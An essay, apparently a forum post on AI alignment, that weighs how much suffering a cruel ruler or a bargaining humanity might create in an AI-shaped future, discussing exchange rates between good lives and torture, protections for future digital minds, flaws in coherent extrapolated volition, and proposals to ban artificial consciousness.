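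The comparison with art partly supports Habryka. A music lover can listen to only one concert tonight, so he wants a different one tomorrow rather than a billion at once. A ruler who wants to watch his victims also has limited attention. If he spent an hour on each and never took a break, he would get through about 8,800 a year, or nine trillion in a billion years. That is a monstrous number of people, but if he kept each victim for only that hour, he would use only one kilowatt at a time. A desire for variety therefore leads to a long series of victims rather than a huge number at once.

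The limit disappears if he wants other people to share the pleasure, as the commenter expected him to. Suppose he settles the space around a star with descendants who share his tastes, and each keeps one victim. Half the minds around that star are then victims. The limit also doesn't apply to someone who wants suffering to exist whether or not anyone is watching. So Habryka's argument works well for personal hatred and fairly well for a solitary spectator, but it doesn't work for a ruler who would found a cruel civilisation.

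A modest amount of cruelty could also spoil the future if there were little good to offset it. The critic who imagined a selfish dictator with a small circle of courtiers pointed out that such a man might create hardly any good. Suppose the dictator uses one gigawatt, leaves the rest of the universe idle, and torments a thousand of the million minds at his court. He has as many victims as a ruler who torments a thousand enemies and fills the universe with happy people, but his victims are a thousandth of everyone who exists. The critic wrote that the scope of terror would be about "the same as the scope of flourishing", and he thought the result might be worse than nothing.

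### When the future is bad on balance

Let $s$ be the share of the ruler's resources that goes to suffering, $g$ the share that goes to good lives, and $X$ the exchange rate between good life-years and life-years of torture. If a good life and a tormented one take the same amount of energy, the future is bad on balance when

$$s\,X > g$$

The total amount of energy doesn't determine whether the future is good or bad overall. A ruler who gets a thousand times richer but spends the same share of his energy on each use makes a good future a thousand times better or a bad one a thousand times worse. Energy that he leaves idle or spends on empty palaces makes no difference.

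Dividing $g$ by $s$ gives the exchange rate at which the good and the bad cancel. Anyone who uses a higher rate should consider that future worse than an empty universe.

| Future | Exchange rate at which good and bad cancel |
|---|---|
| 1,000 enemies, and good lives for everyone else around one star | $4 \times 10^{20}$ |
| one millionth of resources on suffering, three tenths on good lives | 300,000 |
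| a court of a million people, 1,000 of them in torment | 999 |
| hell for one person in a hundred, good lives for the rest | 99 |
| one victim for every happy descendant | 1 |

Few people know their own exchange rate, but imagining a single life with the same proportions helps. An exchange rate of 300,000 corresponds to a good life of 80 years that includes two hours and twenty minutes of torture. Someone who thinks such a life is barely worth living has roughly that exchange rate. If one person in a hundred were in hell, the equivalent life would include nearly ten months of torture. Plenty of people would accept a life with the two hours and twenty minutes, but probably far fewer would accept one with the ten months.

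The condition also applies to probabilities. Habryka guesses that there is a 3 per cent chance that Putin actively wants torture. If a ruler who wanted it would devote all resources to it, and one who didn't would devote them all to good lives, the gamble is bad for anybody whose exchange rate is above 32. If the cruel ruler would instead devote only a millionth of resources to suffering, and either ruler would devote three tenths to good lives, the threshold rises to ten million. How much a cruel ruler would devote to suffering therefore matters far more here than how likely such a ruler is. A person could accept Habryka's 3 per cent and still reject the gamble, or think his guess ten times too low and accept it.

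### Whether pain and pleasure cost the same

So far, tormented minds and happy minds have taken the same amount of energy. If $c_s$ is the energy for a year of suffering and $c_g$ the energy for a year of good life, the future is bad on balance when

$$X > \frac{g}{s} \times \frac{c_s}{c_g}$$

If a tormented mind used a tenth as much energy as a happy one, every figure in the table would be a tenth as large.

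Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, asked how much pain or pleasure computers could produce per joule if they were designed to maximize one or the other. He called such material "hedonium" if it produces pleasure and "dolorium" if it produces pain. He started by assuming that the two would be equally efficient, because pain and pleasure both seem to involve memory, decisions and awareness, and so should make similar demands on a computer.

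Human experience suggests otherwise, since the worst pains seem much stronger than the best pleasures. Shulman attributes this to evolution. A fatal injury deprives an animal of far more offspring than it can gain from one act of sex, so evolution made the pain of injury stronger than the pleasure of sex. A designer who wants to maximise pleasure isn't bound by this imbalance, and could make pleasure far more intense than any humans know.

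A commenter called Gwern doubted that there are as many pleasant mental states as painful ones, because far more physical states are deadly than healthy. He also suggested that pleasure might correspond to orderly states and pain to disorderly ones, in which case pleasure would take more energy to create and maintain. Shulman replied that he had already answered this kind of evolutionary argument. Evolution linked pain to damage because damage is bad for animals, but an artificial mind doesn't have to copy that link.

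Knutsson (2017), in a reply to Shulman, objected to the question itself. To determine whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, someone would first have to define a unit of each, and a unit of pleasure is just as unclear. One proposal is the smallest difference that a person can notice, but it is hard to say what that would mean for a fish, let alone for future hardware. Knutsson added that a computer could produce a large total of mild pain without producing any severe pain. Even if machines for pain and pleasure took the same resources to run, the one for pain might be easier to build.

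In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, the philosopher Ole Martin Moen argues that pleasure and pain are opposite sides of one dimension of experience, as heat and cold are of temperature. If he is right, it would be reasonable to look for a common unit, but we would still have to find one. Magnus Vinding, writing for the Center for Reducing Suffering, questions whether pleasure can be as intense as pain. If people are moved mainly by the wish to be rid of needs and discomforts, there may be nothing better than being perfectly content, and so no pleasure to match the worst pain.

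Shulman's symmetry is a fair guess in the absence of evidence, but Knutsson is right that it isn't a finding. This may not matter much. People's exchange rates probably differ by factors of thousands or millions, so a tenfold difference in the energy required would change the verdict only for people who were already nearly undecided. An error by a factor of a million could change it for many more people, and these arguments don't rule one out.

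Shulman also suspected that people who give pain much more weight than pleasure do so partly because they have never felt pleasures as intense as those hedonium would produce, and that they would change their minds somewhat if they had felt both extremes. He may be right, but very few people have felt the worst pains either, and someone who had felt both extremes might give pain even more weight than before.

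### A tenth of a second in ten thousand years

Habryka thinks it is confused to let a small amount of torture outweigh an enormous amount of good. He asked one critic to imagine a great and fulfilling life that contains 100 milliseconds of torture once in 10,000 years. That is about 3 parts in $10^{13}$ of the time. Habryka described the life as 99.99999999 per cent great, which would leave about half a minute for torture every 10,000 years. Most people would presumably accept the life with 100 milliseconds of torture, and if they do, they seem to need less than three trillion seconds of great life to outweigh one second of torture.

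The critic answered that this follows only under three assumptions. The first is that a long torture differs from a very short one only in length. The second is that good is, in the philosopher John Broome's term, separable across moments, which means roughly that we can value each moment on its own and then combine the results. The third is that good is separable across people in the same way.

The assumption about length is the easiest to doubt. A tenth of a second is hardly long enough to notice. It leaves no time for dread, exhaustion or despair, and much of what makes a year of torture terrible is that it has gone on so long and isn't going to stop. If we scale down the ratio of a thousand tortured enemies to a star full of good lives to fit Habryka's ten thousand years, the torture lasts less than a billionth of a second, which nobody could feel. Habryka could repair the example by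 lengthening the life. At his original ratio, an hour of torture would come once in about 360 million years, which is a fairer offer that many people might still take.

Lengthening the life doesn't support the assumption that a trade-off acceptable within one life is also acceptable between people. In Habryka's example, the person who suffers for a tenth of a second also enjoys the ten thousand years. Bob gets all of the torture, and somebody else enjoys the rest of the universe. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians treat society as if it were one person, who can sensibly accept a loss now for a gain later. I may accept an hour of pain for my own benefit, but it doesn't follow that I may impose it on you for my benefit.

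In a well-known example from T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station and is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones immediately, however many people are watching. If he is right, we can't add up the viewers' small pleasures until they outweigh Jones's agony. But a ruler's happy subjects would gain whole lives rather than fifteen minutes of football, so someone could agree about Jones and still think that enough good lives outweigh Bob's torture.

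Refusing to add up small pains has its own difficulties. Suppose no number of mosquito bites could be as bad as two years of torture. Most people would say that a pain very slightly milder than the torture, but lasting many times as long, is worse. They would say the same of the next step, to a pain slightly milder again and much longer still. After enough steps you reach mosquito bites that go on for an immensely long time, and if each step makes things worse, the bites are worse than the torture. Larry Temkin's *A Continuum Argument for Intransitivity* (1996) uses a similar argument to suggest that "worse than" may not carry over from step to step as people assume. Anyone who wants to keep that assumption has to accept that enough bites outweigh torture, or find a step at which a slightly milder but far longer pain is not worse. The critic admitted that his own position had awkward consequences,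 and said that Habryka's did too.

Another commenter went further and said he would rather have no future at all than a new paradise in which one person suffers for as long as physics allows. His exchange rate is in effect infinite, so he would reject such a future whenever $s$ is above zero, even if Bob takes only a kilowatt and no matter how many galaxies of happy people there are.

But he was less sure about a paradise for people who already exist. Their goals matter to him in a way that merely possible people's goals don't, so in that case he would accept some finite exchange rate. He also didn't think it was up to him to decide which risks other people take with their own lives. He could accept a whole civilisation choosing a much happier future with some risk of terrible suffering, if its members didn't know who would suffer. He would find this easier to accept if anyone could opt out,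 but a mind that a ruler creates in order to torture it is given no choice.

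## Whether protecting existing people prevents new victims

A ruler with the resources of a star could make far more than eight billion people suffer, so almost all the victims of suffering on a cosmic scale would be people who don't exist yet. In *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, Habryka finds this reassuring, because he expects very few rulers to want new victims. A rule protecting people might also be reassuring, if those who build the ruler's machines or help him to power can insist on one that he can't later repeal. How much suffering the rule prevents depends on whom it covers.

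### Three kinds of protection

Fixed-list protection covers the people alive when the rule is made. Rolling protection covers whoever exists at any given time, so a baby born tomorrow is protected from birth. A creation rule limits which minds anyone may create. In the table, fixed-list and rolling protection forbid making a protected mind suffer severely, and the creation rule forbids creating a mind that will suffer severely.

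| Possible victim | Does a fixed list help? | Does rolling protection help? | Does a creation rule help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob himself | yes | yes | no, he already exists |
| a copy of Bob | only if the copy counts as Bob | yes | yes, if copying counts as creating |
| a new person made to be an enemy | no | yes | yes |
| a being made to worship | no | only if it suffers | only if it would suffer |
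| an animal | only if the list includes animals | only if the rule covers animals | perhaps not, if animals breed by themselves |
| a mind run for an hour and deleted | no | only if protection starts at once | yes, if anyone finds out |

A fixed list of protected people stops a ruler who hates particular people on it and would accept no substitute. It doesn't reduce the number of victims if the ruler doesn't care who they are. If he wants a thousand people to terrorise and everyone alive is on the list, he can make a thousand new people. The list could even increase the number of victims. Suppose a ruler hates Bob, can't touch him, and finds hurting a copy of him only a thousandth as satisfying. He might make a thousand copies to compensate.

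American slavery shows how a protection can leave out the unborn. From 1808 the United States banned the import of slaves, which protected people in Africa, though smugglers broke the law. The ban did not protect the future children of people already enslaved, and slaveholders relied on those births. The number of enslaved people grew from about 1.2 million in 1810 to nearly 4 million in 1860, growth that the ban neither caused nor prevented.

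Rolling protection would remove the point of creating victims, because the ruler would have to leave them alone once he had them. But it has to apply from their first moment. Suppose the machines that enforce it take one second to register a new mind. If the ruler runs a mind a million times faster than a human brain, it lives through eleven and a half days in that second. He can torture it the whole time, delete it and start the next, and get through more than thirty million victims a year. (Running a mind that fast would take about a gigawatt, which he could easily spare.)

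The protection also has to cover every mind that can suffer. If it leaves out animals, or digital minds below a certain complexity, a ruler who wants suffering for its own sake will look for victims among them. He might also design minds that fall just outside the definition of a protected mind, as companies design products to avoid a tax.

He might also build a mind that is in agony because of how he made it, and never touch it again. A rule against hurting protected minds might not forbid this, since he did everything before there was a mind to protect. Rolling protection therefore also needs either a duty to relieve suffering or a creation rule. A creation rule alone would not help Bob, and a very broad one, such as a ban on all new digital minds, would also prevent happy ones.

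### Obligations to people who don't exist yet

People who favour a fixed list may think morality is about how we treat actual people. The philosopher Jan Narveson argued in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967) that nobody has a duty to have children just because the children would be happy, since nobody misses out if they are never born. But he thought it was wrong to have a child who would be miserable, because that child would have a complaint against its parents. His view therefore still takes future victims into account.

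Jeff McMahan named this pair of beliefs the Asymmetry in *Problems of Population Theory* (1981). Many people hold both, but they are hard to justify together, because if the misery in a life is a reason not to start it, the happiness in a life ought to be a reason to start it. Johann Frick responds in *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry* (2020) by comparing creating people to making promises. You have a reason not to make a promise you will break, but no reason to make promises just so that you can keep them. On this view, creating a mind in order to torture it is like making a promise you intend to break.

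The Asymmetry supports a rule that forbids creating miserable lives but doesn't require creating happy ones. Taken strictly, it also undermines the earlier comparison, in which happy new people could outweigh torture. If creating happy people has no value in itself, they can't outweigh torture, and a future with trillions of them and one tormented copy of Bob is worse than an empty universe. Someone who finds that too harsh could say that happy lives can make up for miserable ones even though nobody has a duty to create them. But then happy lives must have some value, which makes it harder to explain why we have no reason to create them.

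Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a child now and so gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child, with a better start. Her actual child can't complain that waiting would have been better for him, because his life is worth living and he would otherwise never have been born. She seems to have made the wrong choice, but it is hard to say whom she harmed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

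A ruler who creates minds that know nothing but agony isn't excused by the fact that they wouldn't otherwise have existed, because their lives are worse than no life at all. Some philosophers doubt that this comparison makes sense, since someone who never exists has no condition, good or bad. Even so, a life can be terrible for the person who lives it. It also doesn't matter that the victims didn't exist when the ruler made his plans. In one of Parfit's examples, someone leaves broken glass in a wood and a child steps on it a hundred years later. The child's injury is as real as it would have been the next day.

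A more careful ruler could make better use of the non-identity problem. Suppose he creates eight billion people, gives each of them eighty good years, and tortures each for one hour. At any moment, his machines are torturing about 11,000 people. He can reply to objections that he created these people only for the sake of that hour, that they would never have lived without it, and that most of them are glad to be alive. A creation rule that forbids only lives worse than nothing would permit this. Rolling protection would forbid the torture because it covers what he does to people once they exist, whatever his reason for creating them.

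Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) includes a case closer to that of the being made to worship. A rich man pays a couple to have a child who will be his slave. They want the money for a yacht and wouldn't otherwise have had the child, whose life will be just worth living. Kavka thought the couple would do wrong by creating a person merely as a means. A worshipper might be better off than this slave, since the ruler could design it to love worshipping and want nothing else. If it really is happy, a rule against suffering gives no reason to interfere, and any objection has to rest on something else, such as its freedom or dignity.

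### Whether torturing a copy hurts Bob

Habryka writes that making trillions of copies of Bob to torture would require an opinionated bet on decision theory and an "oddly enlightened perspective" on other people's values. He doesn't explain this, but he probably means that the ruler would need a theory under which torturing the copies makes things worse for Bob, and would have to take seriously what Bob cares about.

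Some philosophers think a person is a particular living body. On this view, a copy of Bob in a computer is somebody else who remembers Bob's childhood, and torturing the copy hurts Bob no more than torturing his twin would. Bob may be horrified if he hears about it, but a faked film of the torture would horrify him just as much.

John Locke and many later philosophers have instead tied identity to memory and other mental connections. The copy has all of Bob's memories, so it has a good claim to be Bob. But every other copy has the same claim, and two people in different rooms can't both be one person. Parfit concluded that what matters to Bob about the future is whether somebody will carry on his memories, intentions and character, not whether that person is Bob. Several people could carry these on at once. If Parfit is right, Bob has good reason to dread the torture of his copies until the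 ruler scans his brain. After the scan, the original Bob and the copy have separate experiences, and the copy's pain isn't in the original Bob's future.

A ruler who wanted to use the copies to frighten Bob would be relying on decision theory. In Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004), Dr Evil is safe in a base on the moon when he gets a message that somebody has made an exact duplicate of him, in a replica of the base, and will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. The duplicate gets the same message. Elga argues that Dr Evil should think there is a 50% chance that he is the duplicate, and so has a strong reason to surrender. By the same reasoning, if Bob knew that a thousand copies of him were waking up in rooms exactly like his, he should be almost certain that he was about to suffer. The threat works only if Bob accepts this reasoning.

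Philosophers disagree about whether exact copies of a mind add any suffering. If a trillion computers run exactly the same mind through the same hour, there might be a trillion experiences or just one that happens in many places. Nick Bostrom argued in *Quantity of Experience* (2006) that there would be a trillion. A ruler who thought exact copies added no suffering could still add more by making each copy slightly different.

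Kaj Sotala replied under Habryka's post that somebody with an obsessive hatred of Bob won't stop to think about decision theory or personal identity. The copy has Bob's voice and begs as Bob would, and that may be enough for the person who hates him. Sotala seems right, and the copies suffer whichever theory of personal identity is true. The theory does matter for a fixed list, because somebody has to decide whether a copy of Bob is on it. If it is, the ruler can alter the copy's name and memories until it no longer counts as Bob but still reminds him of Bob. Rolling protection avoids the question because it covers any copy that can suffer.

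### Bargains among everyone alive

Everyone alive, rather than a single ruler, might control the future and bargain over it. Yudkowsky's plan to combine the extrapolated volitions of all humankind needs a way to settle disagreements, so in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* he borrows Bostrom's idea of a parliament in which a delegate represents each person's wishes. A delegate who cares intensely about one decision can use most of its influence on it. Yudkowsky expects that a small minority could protect animals this way, because most people in a rich future would gain little from hurting them.

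With a simple majority vote, 51 per cent of people could do anything they liked to the other 49 per cent. To guard against this, Bostrom's parliament requires delegates to negotiate as if one vote would be drawn at random and carried out, even though the option with the most votes actually wins. Delegates in the majority can't count on winning under that assumption, so they have a reason to compromise.

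Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, showed that this rule gives extra influence to people who want to hurt others. A commenter pointed out that five people with a cake would have the same problem if one of them liked spanking. Suppose, to put numbers on it, that sharing the cake is worth 1 to each of the other four and a spanking is worth −5. If they drew a vote at random, each of the four could expect

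$$\frac{4}{5}\times 1 - \frac{1}{5}\times 5 = -0.2$$

which is worse than nothing. So the four will let the fifth have the whole cake if he agrees not to spank anybody, although they could easily outvote him. More generally, if a fraction $f$ of people want to hurt everyone else, and the harm is $h$ times as bad as the good outcome is good, the others will give up everything to avoid the draw when

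$$h > \frac{1-f}{f}$$

In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the objection. If 1 per cent of people would like to create hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as heaven is good, he wrote, they can "steal the entire future". Reflection would have to change nearly all of these people's minds to prevent this. In the surveys described earlier, 11 to 25 per cent of people supported building a hell. Even if 99 per cent of them changed their minds, the rest could still take the entire future if hell were at least 400 to 900 times, roughly, as bad as heaven is good.

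Fanatics might not settle for wealth. Cederborg imagines some who want the AI to punish all heretics as severely as it can. The heretics' delegates would rather accept a lesser punishment for certain than face a small chance of the worst one, and the lesser punishment can be almost anything as long as the AI can think of something far worse. In his example, the AI creates $10^{15}$ new minds for each heretic, designs them so that the heretic will care about them as much as possible, and torments them for $10^{15}$ subjective years. For eight billion heretics, that would take the output of about twenty stars. A fixed list that protected only the heretics themselves from torture wouldn't prevent any of this.

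Bostrom had suggested the parliament to help a single person who is unsure which moral theory is right. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025), also by Cederborg, explains why the flaw hardly matters in that case. The moral theories a person takes seriously don't usually imply that the AI should torture the other theories, but some people do want to torture other people.

The obvious fixes also have problems. Without the imaginary draw, a bare majority has complete power again. Another method rescales everyone's preferences to vary by the same amount across the possible options, then adds them up. But a man who loves exactly one option and hates all the others equally would then have an enormous preference for that option, and he could outvote billions. If the AI instead made only changes that leave nobody worse off, it could never do anything, since among billions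 of people somebody will object to any change, if only because it lets heretics escape punishment.

Cederborg's amendment gives each person a say over wishes that concern them. A wish about Steve counts only if it reflects concern for his well-being or if he would approve of counting it. The fanatics' wish to punish Steve meets neither condition, so their delegates can't use it to threaten him. Cederborg accepts that an AI with this amendment would not always do what the group wants. If Dave likes cracking his knuckles and everybody else wants him to become someone who doesn't, an AI that served the group would alter his mind, while one with the amendment would leave him alone.

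The exception for well-being may be too broad. An inquisitor who burns heretics to save their souls sincerely cares what happens to them. Cederborg expects any common-sense reading of the rule to solve the problem, but people who believe in hell might read it differently. The AI could require Steve's approval in every case, but then it would have to ignore friends who wanted to stop him from hurting himself.

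A more serious limitation is that the amendment protects only the people whose wishes the AI consults, all of whom are already alive. If someone wants to hurt Steve by tormenting minds that Steve loves, the AI should ignore that wish because it concerns Steve. But the amendment doesn't cover a wish to create minds and torment them for pleasure, since that concerns nobody the AI consults. Cruelty may even remain an advantage in the bargaining, because compassionate delegates would still give up a great deal to save the new minds.

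One reader of Cederborg's 2025 post doubted that anyone would build such an AI first, because its developers would prefer one that followed their own instructions. The reader may well be right, but that would again mean a single ruler with nobody to bargain with.

### Who speaks for future minds

Yudkowsky calls a similar danger the "selfish bastards" problem. Suppose that 90 per cent of humanity, even after reflection, want rights for themselves but also want to create artificial people and hurt them, and want this strongly enough to override everyone else in the parliament. Yudkowsky suggests giving the people who contributed to the AI one yes-or-no vote on the plan, based on their extrapolated volitions. If they reject it, the AI makes a second plan that leaves out any part of a person's volition that would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power. If they reject that too,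 the AI shuts down. This would save the artificial people only if the contributors cared about them, and a ruler who had paid for the whole project might have the only vote that counted.

Consulting the future minds themselves might seem fairer, but Yudkowsky counts only living humans, partly because animals or aliens might have horrible wishes and partly because living humans can always choose to protect others. He also notes that beings elsewhere in the universe aren't here to withdraw their support. That is a reason to expect people to leave them out, but hardly a reason to think it just, and it applies equally to minds that don't exist yet. Metzinger (2021) observes in *Artificial Suffering* that future self-conscious machines have no representation in any country's politics.

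Giving digital minds the vote would be dangerous too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom warn in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) that whoever could make the most copies might then control elections. A ruler could fill the parliament with worshippers, because a mind that doesn't exist yet has no wishes, and its maker can decide what it will want.

It seems safer to protect future minds without giving them votes, and to appoint someone to object on their behalf. Israel's parliament tried something like this for future humans in 2001, when it appointed a commissioner for future generations who could comment on proposed laws. Nobody replaced him when his term ended in 2006, and an absolute ruler could get rid of such an advocate even more easily.

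### Banning minds that could suffer

Metzinger would rather prevent such minds from existing, at least for now. He proposes a worldwide ban until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He argues that nobody should risk a huge and perhaps irreversible increase in suffering without very good reasons. We have no theory of suffering that applies to machines, so nobody can work out how large the risk is. He wants research on that risk to continue during the ban, and governments could end the ban early or extend it depending on the results.

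*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) calls this argument unsound as it stands, because it rests on a category error. If machines are the wrong kind of thing to suffer, there can be no digital victims and the ban is unnecessary. But Metzinger's case for caution requires only that nobody knows machines will never be conscious.

A narrower rule might allow conscious machines that can't suffer. Metzinger lists conditions that he thinks all suffering requires, such as a conscious picture of oneself, which lets a mind experience pain as its own. If engineers could leave out any one of them, the machine wouldn't suffer. But *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) raises doubts about whether a conscious machine could have something that serves the function of pain without suffering. Metzinger also expects companies to find suffering attractive if it helps machines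 learn faster.

*Digital Suffering* (Saad, 2023) summarises Access, Monitor, Prevent, a proposal by Saad and Adam Bradley under which people would create advanced digital systems only if they could know what those systems experienced. The proposal relies on a thought experiment called "dancing qualia". Suppose a surgeon gives you a chip that does exactly what one part of your brain does, and a switch that changes between the chip and that part. If the chip produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth might make a tomato look red, then blue. Yet you would never notice, because you would think and say the same things throughout. It seems absurd that you could miss such a change, so a computer that works in the same way as a brain probably has the same experiences. We could then learn what a digital mind feels by finding the human brain states that match its own.

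The method is most convincing for minds that work much like ours. A robot designed from scratch might have no states that match a human's, and anyone following the proposal would then have to avoid building it.

Better ways to detect suffering could also help people who want to cause it. A sadist who cares whether victims really suffer could use a reliable test to check. Metzinger passes on a warning from Magnus Vinding that malevolent people could use a deeper understanding of suffering to produce it more effectively. Metzinger adds that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might itself create the first case of it.

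Even with a good test, inspectors would have to know what every computer was running. A computer running one digital victim might use no more electricity than a small heater, and it would look like any other from outside. Larger crimes would be harder to hide, because a billion victims would take a terawatt, about a twentieth of all the energy humanity uses now. A ban could therefore probably prevent crimes on that scale more reliably than the creation of a single victim.

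A ruler who controls the inspectors doesn't need to hide anything. A ban might still delay the discovery of how to make suffering minds until after the most dangerous period, but it couldn't keep that knowledge from him for a billion years. The other possibility is to build machines that refuse to run a suffering mind no matter who gives the order, including the ruler, but he would try to stop anyone from building them.
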